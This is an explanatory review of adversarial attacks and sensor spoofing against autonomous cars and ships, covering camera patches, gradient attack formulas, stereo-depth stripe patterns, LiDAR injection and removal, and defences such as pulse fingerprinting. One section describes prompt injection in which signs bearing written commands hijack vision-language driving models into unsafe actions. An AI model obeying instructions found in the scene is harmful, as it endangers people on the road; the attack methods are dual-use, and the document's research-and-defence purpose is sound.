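# Adversarial attacks and sensor spoofing against autonomous vehicles and vessels

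## How autonomous vehicles and vessels sense, locate and decide

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself for some or all of a journey. An autonomous vessel is a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. Both rely on camera images, laser and radar echoes and satellite positions, and vessels also use the reports that other ships broadcast about themselves. Attackers can falsify all of these. An adversarial attack alters or creates an input so that a machine-learning model makes an error, such as a printed pattern that prevents a detector from finding a stop sign. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as genuine, such as a counterfeit satellite signal that shifts a ship's computed position. The harm that results depends on the software that turns sensor data into steering commands.

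### A car approaching a junction

A self-driving car's sensors take new measurements many times a second. Its camera records colour and texture in fine detail but doesn't measure depth, so software has to estimate distance from a flat image. LiDAR measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to reflect back from a surface. Sweeping the pulses across many angles produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points in one scan. One unit can capture millions of points a second, according to *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024). Many systems condense these points into a coarser grid before processing them further.

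Radar times radio echoes in much the same way but produces a blurrier picture. The shift in an echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, computes its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Inertial sensors measure the car's acceleration and rotation. They need no outside signal, but their small errors add up over time when no other sensor corrects them.

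Perception turns the measurements into a list of named objects, such as a stop sign 40 metres ahead on the right and a cyclist 15 metres ahead. Neural networks perform most of this task, and a tracker then links detections of the same object across successive frames. Localization determines the car's position, which must be accurate enough to identify its lane. For this reason, self-driving cars compare GNSS or camera data with high-definition maps and rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, according to *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Prediction estimates the cyclist's path over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, in this case to stay behind the cyclist and stop at the line, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The process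 then repeats with measurements from the car's new position.

### End-to-end driving models

Some systems replace these separate stages with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor input into driving commands such as "brake" or into a planned path. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the open-source entries to a public driving competition in the CARLA simulator. Early entries mostly turned images straight into commands. Later ones tend to predict waypoints, a string of points along the desired path, and leave the steering to a PID controller, a standard formula that makes corrections based on the current error, its running total and its rate of change. Two of the entries also have a safety rule that makes the car steer for the next GPS target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

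So a system labelled "end-to-end" often combines a network with conventional parts, and those parts can block an attack. In the simulator, some adversarial patches (printed or displayed patterns that mislead a model when a camera sees them) made the network predict the wrong steering, but the controller or the GPS rule then overrode the prediction. Attacks meant to stop the car transferred between driving agents more easily than attacks meant to steer it, because steering attacks also had to get past these extra parts. However, Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the GPS signal, and the GPS rule protects the car only while the position is correct.

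Modular systems have one practical advantage for defenders because engineers can inspect the object list that perception passes to planning. A purely end-to-end network produces no such list.

### A ship crossing a channel

A cargo ship in a busy channel can detect another ship crossing from the right with marine radar, which sweeps a rotating beam and measures the range and bearing of whatever reflects it, even in darkness and fog. Radar doesn't identify the other ship. That information comes from AIS, the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. International rules require AIS on all ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size, according to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) from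 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The position in an AIS message normally comes from the sender's own GNSS receiver, so AIS is telemetry, data that a vessel reports about itself and that nobody else has measured. A human crew would compare it with the radar, the electronic chart, the radio and the view from the window. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) recommends the same practice for ship AI.

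The safety code for autonomous ships in the same IMO report divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. The car industry uses different terms for similar work. Situational awareness includes perception and prediction. The system matches another ship's radar echo to its AIS report and projects both ships' paths to estimate how close they will pass. Collision avoidance chooses a change of course or speed under the international collision regulations, and route execution carries it out.

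How much of this a machine does varies from ship to ship. For a review of its treaties that it completed for safety rules in 2021, IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* page lists:

- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board in charge.
- Degree two: control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
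- Degree three: control from another location, with nobody on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Researchers still use these degrees, but the code instead defines "modes of operation" and applies them to each function separately, so a ship may have autonomous collision avoidance and an ordinary engine-room crew. IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* page lists May 2026 as the code's adoption date and 1 July 2026 as its start date. The code is not yet mandatory. It calls for a human master, on board or ashore, who is responsible for each such ship and has the means to intervene. Walter and colleagues describe degree four as still theoretical, and built their test system to assist remote operators of degree-three vessels. A person ashore is a limited safeguard because they see the same camera, radar and AIS feeds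 that an attacker may have falsified.

### Predict, compare, correct

Sensor measurements on cars and ships are noisy, arrive at different times and conflict with one another. A common remedy is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of quantities such as position and speed, and of how uncertain that estimate is. Navigation systems use it to combine GNSS with inertial sensor data, and tracking systems use it to follow other road users and ships.

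It works in a cycle. Suppose a ship is heading north at 5 metres a second. Ten seconds after the last estimate, the filter predicts that the ship is 50 metres further north. A new GNSS fix arrives and puts it 58 metres further north. The difference between the predicted measurement and the one received, here 8 metres, is the residual. The filter then corrects its estimate by moving part of the way towards the measurement:

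new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

The gain, in this simple case a number between 0 and 1, depends on how uncertain the prediction and the fix are relative to each other. If they are equally uncertain, the gain is one half and the new estimate is 54 metres. With a much less accurate receiver, the estimate would barely move from the prediction. The cycle then repeats from the corrected position.

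A system can also use the residual to detect false positions. A fix that suddenly jumps two kilometres produces a very large residual, so the system can reject it. A false position that drifts gradually is harder to detect, because each residual stays within the range of ordinary noise while the estimate follows the false signal.

### Three ways in, and what the attacker knows

An attacker can change the scene itself by sticking a patch on a sign, painting marks on a road or leaving an odd-shaped object on the roadside. The sensors still measure the scene correctly, and the error arises in the model that interprets their measurements.

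An attacker can also leave the scene unchanged and alter the signal that reaches the sensor, by aiming laser pulses at a LiDAR or radio signals at a GNSS receiver. Jamming overwhelms the true signal with noise so that the receiver gets no usable reading, while spoofing supplies a false reading. Jamming is usually cruder, and the victim can generally tell that something is missing, whereas successful spoofing leaves a normal-looking position on the display.

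An attacker can also change data after a sensor has measured it. Malware might edit images between the camera and the neural network, or a crew might falsify the position its ship reports over AIS while the ship's GPS receiver works correctly. This usually requires inside access. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks attacks from outside the vehicle as the easiest to mount and attacks from inside as the hardest. It also includes tampering with a model's training data, which happens before the vehicle ever moves.

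An attacker's knowledge of the target matters as much as their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals and can calculate which changes to an image will do the most damage. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and a black-box attacker has none. Black-box attackers often build the attack on another model that is available to them and rely on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works on a different one. Across the 21 papers in the taxonomy, most attackers had white-box access to the model but hardly any inside knowledge of the surrounding system. Only four papers took a black-box approach to the model. Manufacturers do not normally publish their networks, so a white-box success rate is best read as an estimate of what an attacker could do after a leak or with a very good substitute model.

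### Why a wrong detection need not cause a crash

Researchers can measure an attack's success at the component level or the system level, and the results can differ greatly. Component-level success means that a single part, usually the object detector, produces the wrong output. System-level success means that the whole vehicle behaves wrongly, such as by running a stop sign, leaving its lane or braking for no reason.

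In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five published combinations of attack and detector, in which the attack is meant to hide stop signs from the detector. They filmed printed signs on a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks succeeded between 5 and 71 per cent of the time against the detectors alone, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of the usual speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

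An attack can make the detector miss a sign in most frames without making the car lose track of it. To filter out flicker, a tracker keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. Researchers tested a setting of six frames, taken from Baidu's Apollo driving software. If misses are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 10 per cent of frames has a one-in-a-million chance of missing it in six consecutive frames. That chance is still only about 12 per cent when the detector misses the sign in 70 per cent of frames, but it rises to 89 per cent when the detector misses it in 98 per cent. The distance at which the misses occur also matters. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack with an overall success rate of 53 per cent, the detector could still find the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20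 metres. Most of the attack's successes came further away, where the detector was already weak.

This is a weakness of those particular attacks and does not guarantee safety. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them around the distances that matter for braking, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. An existing attack on pedestrian detection, which uses a patterned T-shirt, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs before any redesign.

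In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding patches on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, although an attack could work every time against a particular car's recognition of a particular sign. The original papers on these attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that these cars store a detected sign until they pass its location. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. The tests measured whether the car's sign-recognition function showed the sign, so even the two successes did not demonstrate a traffic violation.

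Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a false vehicle planted in LiDAR data. To cause hard braking directly, it would have to appear within about five metres of the car, which is difficult to achieve against modern sensors. A false vehicle at medium range that moves consistently from frame to frame is easier to produce. The tracker accepts it, the prediction stage extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports a camera version of this attack. A fixed camouflage pattern changed in appearance as the approaching car's viewing angle changed, so the estimated position of the camouflaged vehicle slid by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres towards the car's path, and the car braked hard. No single shift was large, but they were all in the same direction, which a tracker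 interprets as motion.

End-to-end systems can be tested in open or closed loop. In an open-loop test, researchers feed a model recorded data and score its output, which does not affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input, and errors can cascade, as *AD²* (2026) points out. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that produce written reasoning along with a path, found that the effect on safety in closed-loop simulation varied with the model and the type of incident, and that open-loop error alone could not capture it. Some of the models drove off the road so often without any attack that the attack's contribution was hard to isolate, so system-level results need to be reported with the unattacked failure rate.

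There is very little evidence of how attacks affect a working autonomous ship. Of the 21 papers in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' taxonomy, 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Their search found two studies of autonomous surface ships, but they excluded both because neither ran the attack against a working system to see what the vessel would do.

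## Changed pixels, patches and signs that mislead cameras

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label, and training adjusts the model's weights until the scores are mostly right. An attacker with white-box access can use the same mathematics to adjust the pixels instead of the weights, so that the model gives wrong scores. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the pixel changes in a single step.

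### One step along the gradient

Let x be an image, written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for that image, and training reduces it. The gradient ∇L contains one entry per pixel, g₁ to gₙ, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the attacker changes the pixels by small amounts δ₁ to δₙ, the new loss is roughly

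L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

To keep the change hard to see, the attacker lets no pixel move by more than ε. The largest possible value of each term is then ε times the absolute value of g. The attacker reaches it by brightening the pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and darkening it by ε where the gradient is negative. For the whole image, that gives

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The formula does not include the size of each gradient entry, because the limit applies to every pixel separately and the attacker has no reason to change any pixel by less than the full allowance.

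A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, sums the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, so the score falls by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

The image's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer detects a stop sign. In an ordinary 8-bit image, a change of 0.01 is only two or three brightness levels out of 256.

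Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its changes are unrelated to the weights, so their effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A model can therefore handle a grainy image and still fail on an attacked image that looks cleaner.

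Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on real networks. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered handwritten digits at an ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, and another misclassified 87 per cent of altered small colour photographs at an ε of 0.1. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model above. This explanation has held up less well than the attack, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation's assumption. The linear model still explains why many tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it only roughly describes how a deep network works.

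### Many small steps

Because a deep network isn't linear, the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate as the pixels move away from it. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. With an ε of 0.01 and steps of 0.0025, a pixel raised five times in a row from its original value would end 0.0125 above it, so the projection brings it back to 0.01 above. A single step of size ε from the original image is the same as the fast gradient sign method.

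In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether the result depends on where the search begins. They started it from 100,000 random points within the permitted range for each of five images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients won't find much stronger examples, but accepted that isolated worse cases could exist. They also used the search to generate training examples, the basis of adversarial training.

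Both formulas assume that the attacker can edit pixels after the camera has captured them. Someone standing at the roadside can't do that.

### Patches that have to work on the road

What a person at the roadside can do is change one part of the scene as much as they like. The limit of "a little, everywhere" becomes "anything, but only here", and the altered image is

altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × patch

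where the mask m is 1 for pixels that the patch covers and 0 for all others. The attacker then uses gradients to adjust the patch alone. Some attackers drop the original image entirely and have a generative model produce a new one, and researchers have applied the patch approach to hiding ships as well as road signs.

A printed patch never reaches the camera exactly as designed. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, so fine detail is lost. An oblique view squeezes the pattern, shadow and glare change its brightness, and a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. A pattern tuned to one photograph often depends on details that these changes remove.

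The usual remedy is to optimize over many simulated views at once. Instead of maximizing the loss for one image, the attacker maximizes its average over random changes of view:

choose the patch p that maximizes the average of L(t(p)) over random views t

Each t is a random combination of distance, angle, brightness and blur. In every round, the attacker's software renders the patch in a batch of these views, calculates a gradient for each, and updates the patch using the average. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that help in only one view, so the patch accumulates changes that help in most of them.

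The resulting patch is usually weaker in any particular view than one made for that view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for signs carrying text, using simulated images of a drone choosing a rooftop to land on. Signs tuned to a single image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but 48 per cent of the time on new ones. Signs tuned to several images succeeded 73 per cent of the time on those images and 71 per cent of the time on new ones.

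Simulated views don't help when the camera can barely see the patch. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) points out that a flat patch on one part of a car fails at other angles and distances, which is why some attackers cover the whole car with a camouflage texture. Chi, Msahli and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2025) that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks but struggle against physical ones, where attackers have more ways to act covertly.

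In the best-known early demonstration, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) misled image models by putting stickers on traffic signs. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, cite it as evidence that adversarial examples persist in the physical world. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The attack was black-box and used randomly varied views to make the signs robust. For several years, almost all the evidence about cars on sale came from tests like this on single systems.

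### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues ran 30 tests on four commercial car models, including tests of the 2018 sticker method, and 28 of the tests had no effect. Nobody had released the code for any of the three attacks they chose, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They generated patches using two publicly available detectors, stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove each car past at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sun. They repeated every test three times.

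Both successful attacks made the same car miss stop signs in all three runs, but the car recognised altered speed-limit signs. One of the attacks used the 2018 method, which had transferred to other models only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper. A 2022 method with a reported transfer rate of 89.8 per cent, which had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed in every test. Transfer between research models was therefore a poor guide to which commercial cars an attack would fool.

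To test whether the cars remembered signs, the researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Against such a car, an attack that hides a sign at only half of the distances where the car could detect it fails every time. When the researchers recalculated published results to account for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had white-box access.

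The car park results only partly fit this explanation. The car that the attacks fooled was among the three that remember signs, while the car without that memory resisted every attack. Remembering signs makes a car harder to attack, but something else, perhaps the detection networks themselves, must account for part of the difference between cars.

The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The slow speed may also have helped the cars by giving each camera more frames in which to find the sign.

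### Signs that vision-language models obey

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Such a model could read a handwritten detour notice that an ordinary sign detector has never learned. An attacker could exploit this ability, because the model may treat words in the scene as instructions. This attack is a form of prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into material that a language model processes.

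In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024), Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues diverted OpenAI's GPT-4V from its assigned task 15.8 per cent of the time by writing instructions onto images. They found that the attack requires a model to read characters and follow instructions well, so improving either skill can make a model easier to attack.

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", extends the idea to vehicles. Burbano and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who can query the model and knows its task and standing instructions. A separate language model generates short phrases and revises them based on which ones fail. An automated search then selects the phrase and the sign's colours together. The wording matters most, but appearance can decide whether the attack works. In one example, the model followed the word on a sign in one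 colour scheme but not in another.

The headline result is an 81.8 per cent success rate against DriveLM, a driving agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. The researchers digitally added signs to recorded street images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and counted how often the agent chose the attacker's action. The test was open-loop, so the agent's choices didn't move a real or simulated car. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, both for images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs and for tests with printed signs and a small robot car.

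| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, recorded street images with digital signs | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL, an open-weight model, gave the attacker's preferred answer in a third of the DriveLM cases, so the signs added about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made the error without a sign, and the signs changed its answer most of the time. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which fits what Kimura and colleagues found.

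The researchers also tested the drone in a closed-loop simulation. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92 per cent of runs with a sign.

In the robot-car test, a second small robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the robot and the sign, photographed the scene, and recorded the model's command. They did not test a full-size car, so the headline of The Decoder's article, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, goes further than the experiments.

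GPT-4o's written explanations show that the failure occurred after it had detected the objects. In one case, the explanation mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. An engineer checking the list of detected objects would have found no errors, so a defence that only looks for missing or invented objects would miss this kind of attack.

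Both models date from 2024, and the researchers used them without training them for driving. A production system might have a separate braking function that overrides the language model, and the experiments can't show how often the attack would succeed despite it. Making the model ignore all text would stop the attack, but as Burbano and colleagues note, it would also stop a vehicle from following legitimate signs held by road workers.

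### Stripes and stereo depth

An attacker can also leave the identity of an object alone and change its apparent distance. A stereo camera estimates depth with two lenses set side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which its position differs between them. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses ÷ disparity

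With lenses 0.3 metres apart and a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a car 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. The calculation is simple once the software has matched the right points. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that matching is the hard part and that errors in it carry through to the 3D result.

Repeated patterns make matching ambiguous because one stripe looks much like the next. Suppose the back of that car has stripes 10 pixels apart in the image. The correct match gives a disparity of 15 pixels, but matching a neighbouring stripe gives 5 or 25 pixels and looks almost as good. If the software picks one of those matches, it places the car 60 or 12 metres away. The first error could delay braking, and the second could trigger it unnecessarily.

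The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study of how such patterns can make machines misjudge distance, led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi with two Japanese universities. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

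The team tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled facility. For conventional algorithms, the researchers changed the software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, they modified the models themselves to fix the cause without relying on more training examples. The university's announcement, from September 2026, gives no success rates for the attacks or the defences. It shows that the effect occurs on real equipment, but not how often it would make a car brake in traffic.

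Earlier experiments suggest that the pattern's details matter. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plainly repeated textures worked well in digital tests but poorly once printed. Adding regular gaps between the textures to form stripes made the patches much more effective, and the striped patches also misled a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle with cameras at the height of a typical SUV approached printed patches and stopped two metres away, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. Repeated blocks were again among the features that made a patch effective.

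*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes the vehicle's estimated depth blend into the background. In tests with a full driving perception system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

A stereo camera can misjudge distance even when only one of its lenses has been tampered with. In one experiment in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratch over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. The scratch produced a streak of light, and in that region the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. The attack requires at least brief access to the vehicle. The paper suggests that an effective defence would probably have to inspect the optics, because the depth output alone doesn't reveal the damage.

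## False and missing objects in LiDAR and radar

LiDAR measures distance by timing light, so an attacker who controls when light reaches the sensor, or which path it takes, can falsify the distance. Stripes on the back of a car won't mislead LiDAR the way they mislead a stereo camera, because LiDAR doesn't match points between two images.

### Distance from time

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and computes

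distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a surface 10 metres away returns the pulse after about 67 nanoseconds. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. The LiDAR sets the point's direction from where it was aiming when it fired. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver 33 nanoseconds after a shot, the LiDAR records a surface 5 metres away in that direction, even on an empty road. A pulse that arrives after 133 nanoseconds puts the surface 20 metres away.

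In the first attack of this kind, in 2015, researchers picked up a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. This method can't make an object appear closer than the attacker's device, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023). The pulse has already travelled as far as the device, and any delay makes the object appear farther away. To make an obstacle appear closer to the car than the device is, the attacker has to predict the next shot and time a pulse to match it, which works only if the LiDAR fires in a regular pattern.

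Injection attacks add points so that the software detects an object that isn't there. Removal attacks displace or erase the points of a real object so that the software misses it. As with road signs, hiding an object is harder than faking one, because an attack that hides a pedestrian has to keep working until the car is too close to stop.

### Why replayed points didn't fool Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether Baidu's Apollo software would detect injected points as an obstacle. By aiming a laser at a LiDAR indoors, they could create about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, across 8 degrees of the horizontal view. They then added such points to street data that Apollo's developers had recorded in California.

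Apollo detected no obstacle from any of the replayed points. The researchers tried the original recordings, 100 different angles around the car, and 100 random shapes. At the intended distance of about 5 metres, 8 degrees spans about 70 centimetres, less than half the width of a car. A real car at that range also returns far more points.

Apollo's detector divides the area around the car into a grid and records features of the points in each cell, such as their number and height. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access to this network and searched for the shifts and rotations of the false points that would raise its estimates most. Optimization alone succeeded 30 per cent of the time on average. It often got stuck in arrangements that no small adjustment could improve, so they combined it with sampling from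 widely different positions, which raised the success rate to about 75 per cent. The starting point mattered much more in this search than in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on images.

The results showed that a few dozen well-placed points could make the system detect a false obstacle, while a crude copy of a wall could not. However, the researchers merged the points with the street data in software, and the resulting emergency stop and the car "frozen" at a traffic light occurred only in Apollo's simulator. Later attackers have used diffusion models to generate entire adversarial scans, but it is also unclear whether a laser could reproduce them.

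Better equipment later made much of this optimization unnecessary. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points in chosen shapes, including the outline of a car, and found that an attacker who could do this didn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector. But only one of the nine LiDAR models they tested allowed such precise control. Cao and colleagues had used that same older model, as had nearly all the studies in between.

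### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Many newer LiDARs vary when they fire. An attacker who mispredicts the firing time by 100 nanoseconds misplaces the false point by 15 metres. If the error changes with every shot, points meant to form a false wall are scattered instead. Some models also use pulse fingerprinting: they send two pulses with a varying gap between them and accept only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but the features also defend against spoofing.

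Random shot timing gives little protection against an attacker who doesn't need to predict it. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker floods the receiver with so many pulses that, for nearly every shot, it detects a false pulse before or instead of the true echo. The object's points end up at random distances, so the detector no longer finds a recognizable shape. In radio terms, this is closer to jamming than to spoofing. Sato and colleagues measured the removal of over 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

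Fingerprinting is a better defence because most of the false pulses have the wrong gap between them, but with enough pulses, some pairs match by chance. An attacker can't keep increasing the pulse rate because the laser overheats. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) got around this limit by using grey-box knowledge of the LiDAR's scanning pattern to concentrate the flood on the moments when the sensor was scanning the object. In tests with stationary equipment, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20 per cent of points from two fingerprinted LiDARs, while the adaptive version removed at least 96 per cent.

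### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

The same study tested these attacks outside the laboratory, on a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Previous experiments had used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. The researchers drove the car, which had a roof-mounted LiDAR, towards a pedestrian on a private, straight and flat road while a roadside device tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood two metres outside the lane.

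The headline result, for a newer LiDAR without fingerprinting, is a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. That is the car's braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, excluding reaction time. The table compares this result with the adaptive attack on a fingerprinted model. The detectors sometimes missed the pedestrian without an attack, so the table also shows those misses, calculated from the published detection rates. All figures are percentages, and the attacks took place at 60 kilometres an hour.

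| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprint: attack success | No fingerprint: missed without attack | Fingerprint: attack success | Fingerprint: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100 | 24 | 100 | 0 |
| 50–60 m | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |

Without fingerprinting, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres when there was no attack, and almost never during one. With fingerprinting, the attack clearly worked at long range, but between 20 and 30 metres its success rate was no higher than the rate at which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. The researchers attribute the drop at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light. Speed made little difference to either attack.

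These drives measured what the detector found, and no driving software controlled the car. To test the effect on driving, the researchers used a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but during a removal attack it hit the car. In a separate injection test, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack. The facilities limited its speed to 5 kilometres an hour in the removal test and 15 in the injection test. The vehicle had an older LiDAR without random timing or fingerprints, and a standard Autoware module that groups nearby points into objects.

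The evidence for a high-speed crash therefore combines two experiments with different vehicles, sensors and detectors. Combining them is plausible because a car can't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. But a commercial robotaxi also has cameras and radar, which might still detect the pedestrian. Attackers have targeted cameras and LiDAR together, however. The equipment cost more than $12,000 and took considerable engineering to build, according to Sato and colleagues' conference slides. Before publication, they notified five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

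### Stronger fingerprints

Adding pulses to the fingerprint would make chance matches rarer, but it would also increase the laser energy emitted in a given time, which eye-safety limits restrict. Spreading the same energy over more pulses would shorten the LiDAR's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, use two pulses and vary both the gap between them and their relative strength. If the pulses leave the LiDAR with strengths of 5 and 3 units and a dark surface returns a thousandth of each, the echoes still have a ratio of 5 to 3. A flood of equally strong pulses may match the gap by chance but will fail the check on relative strength.

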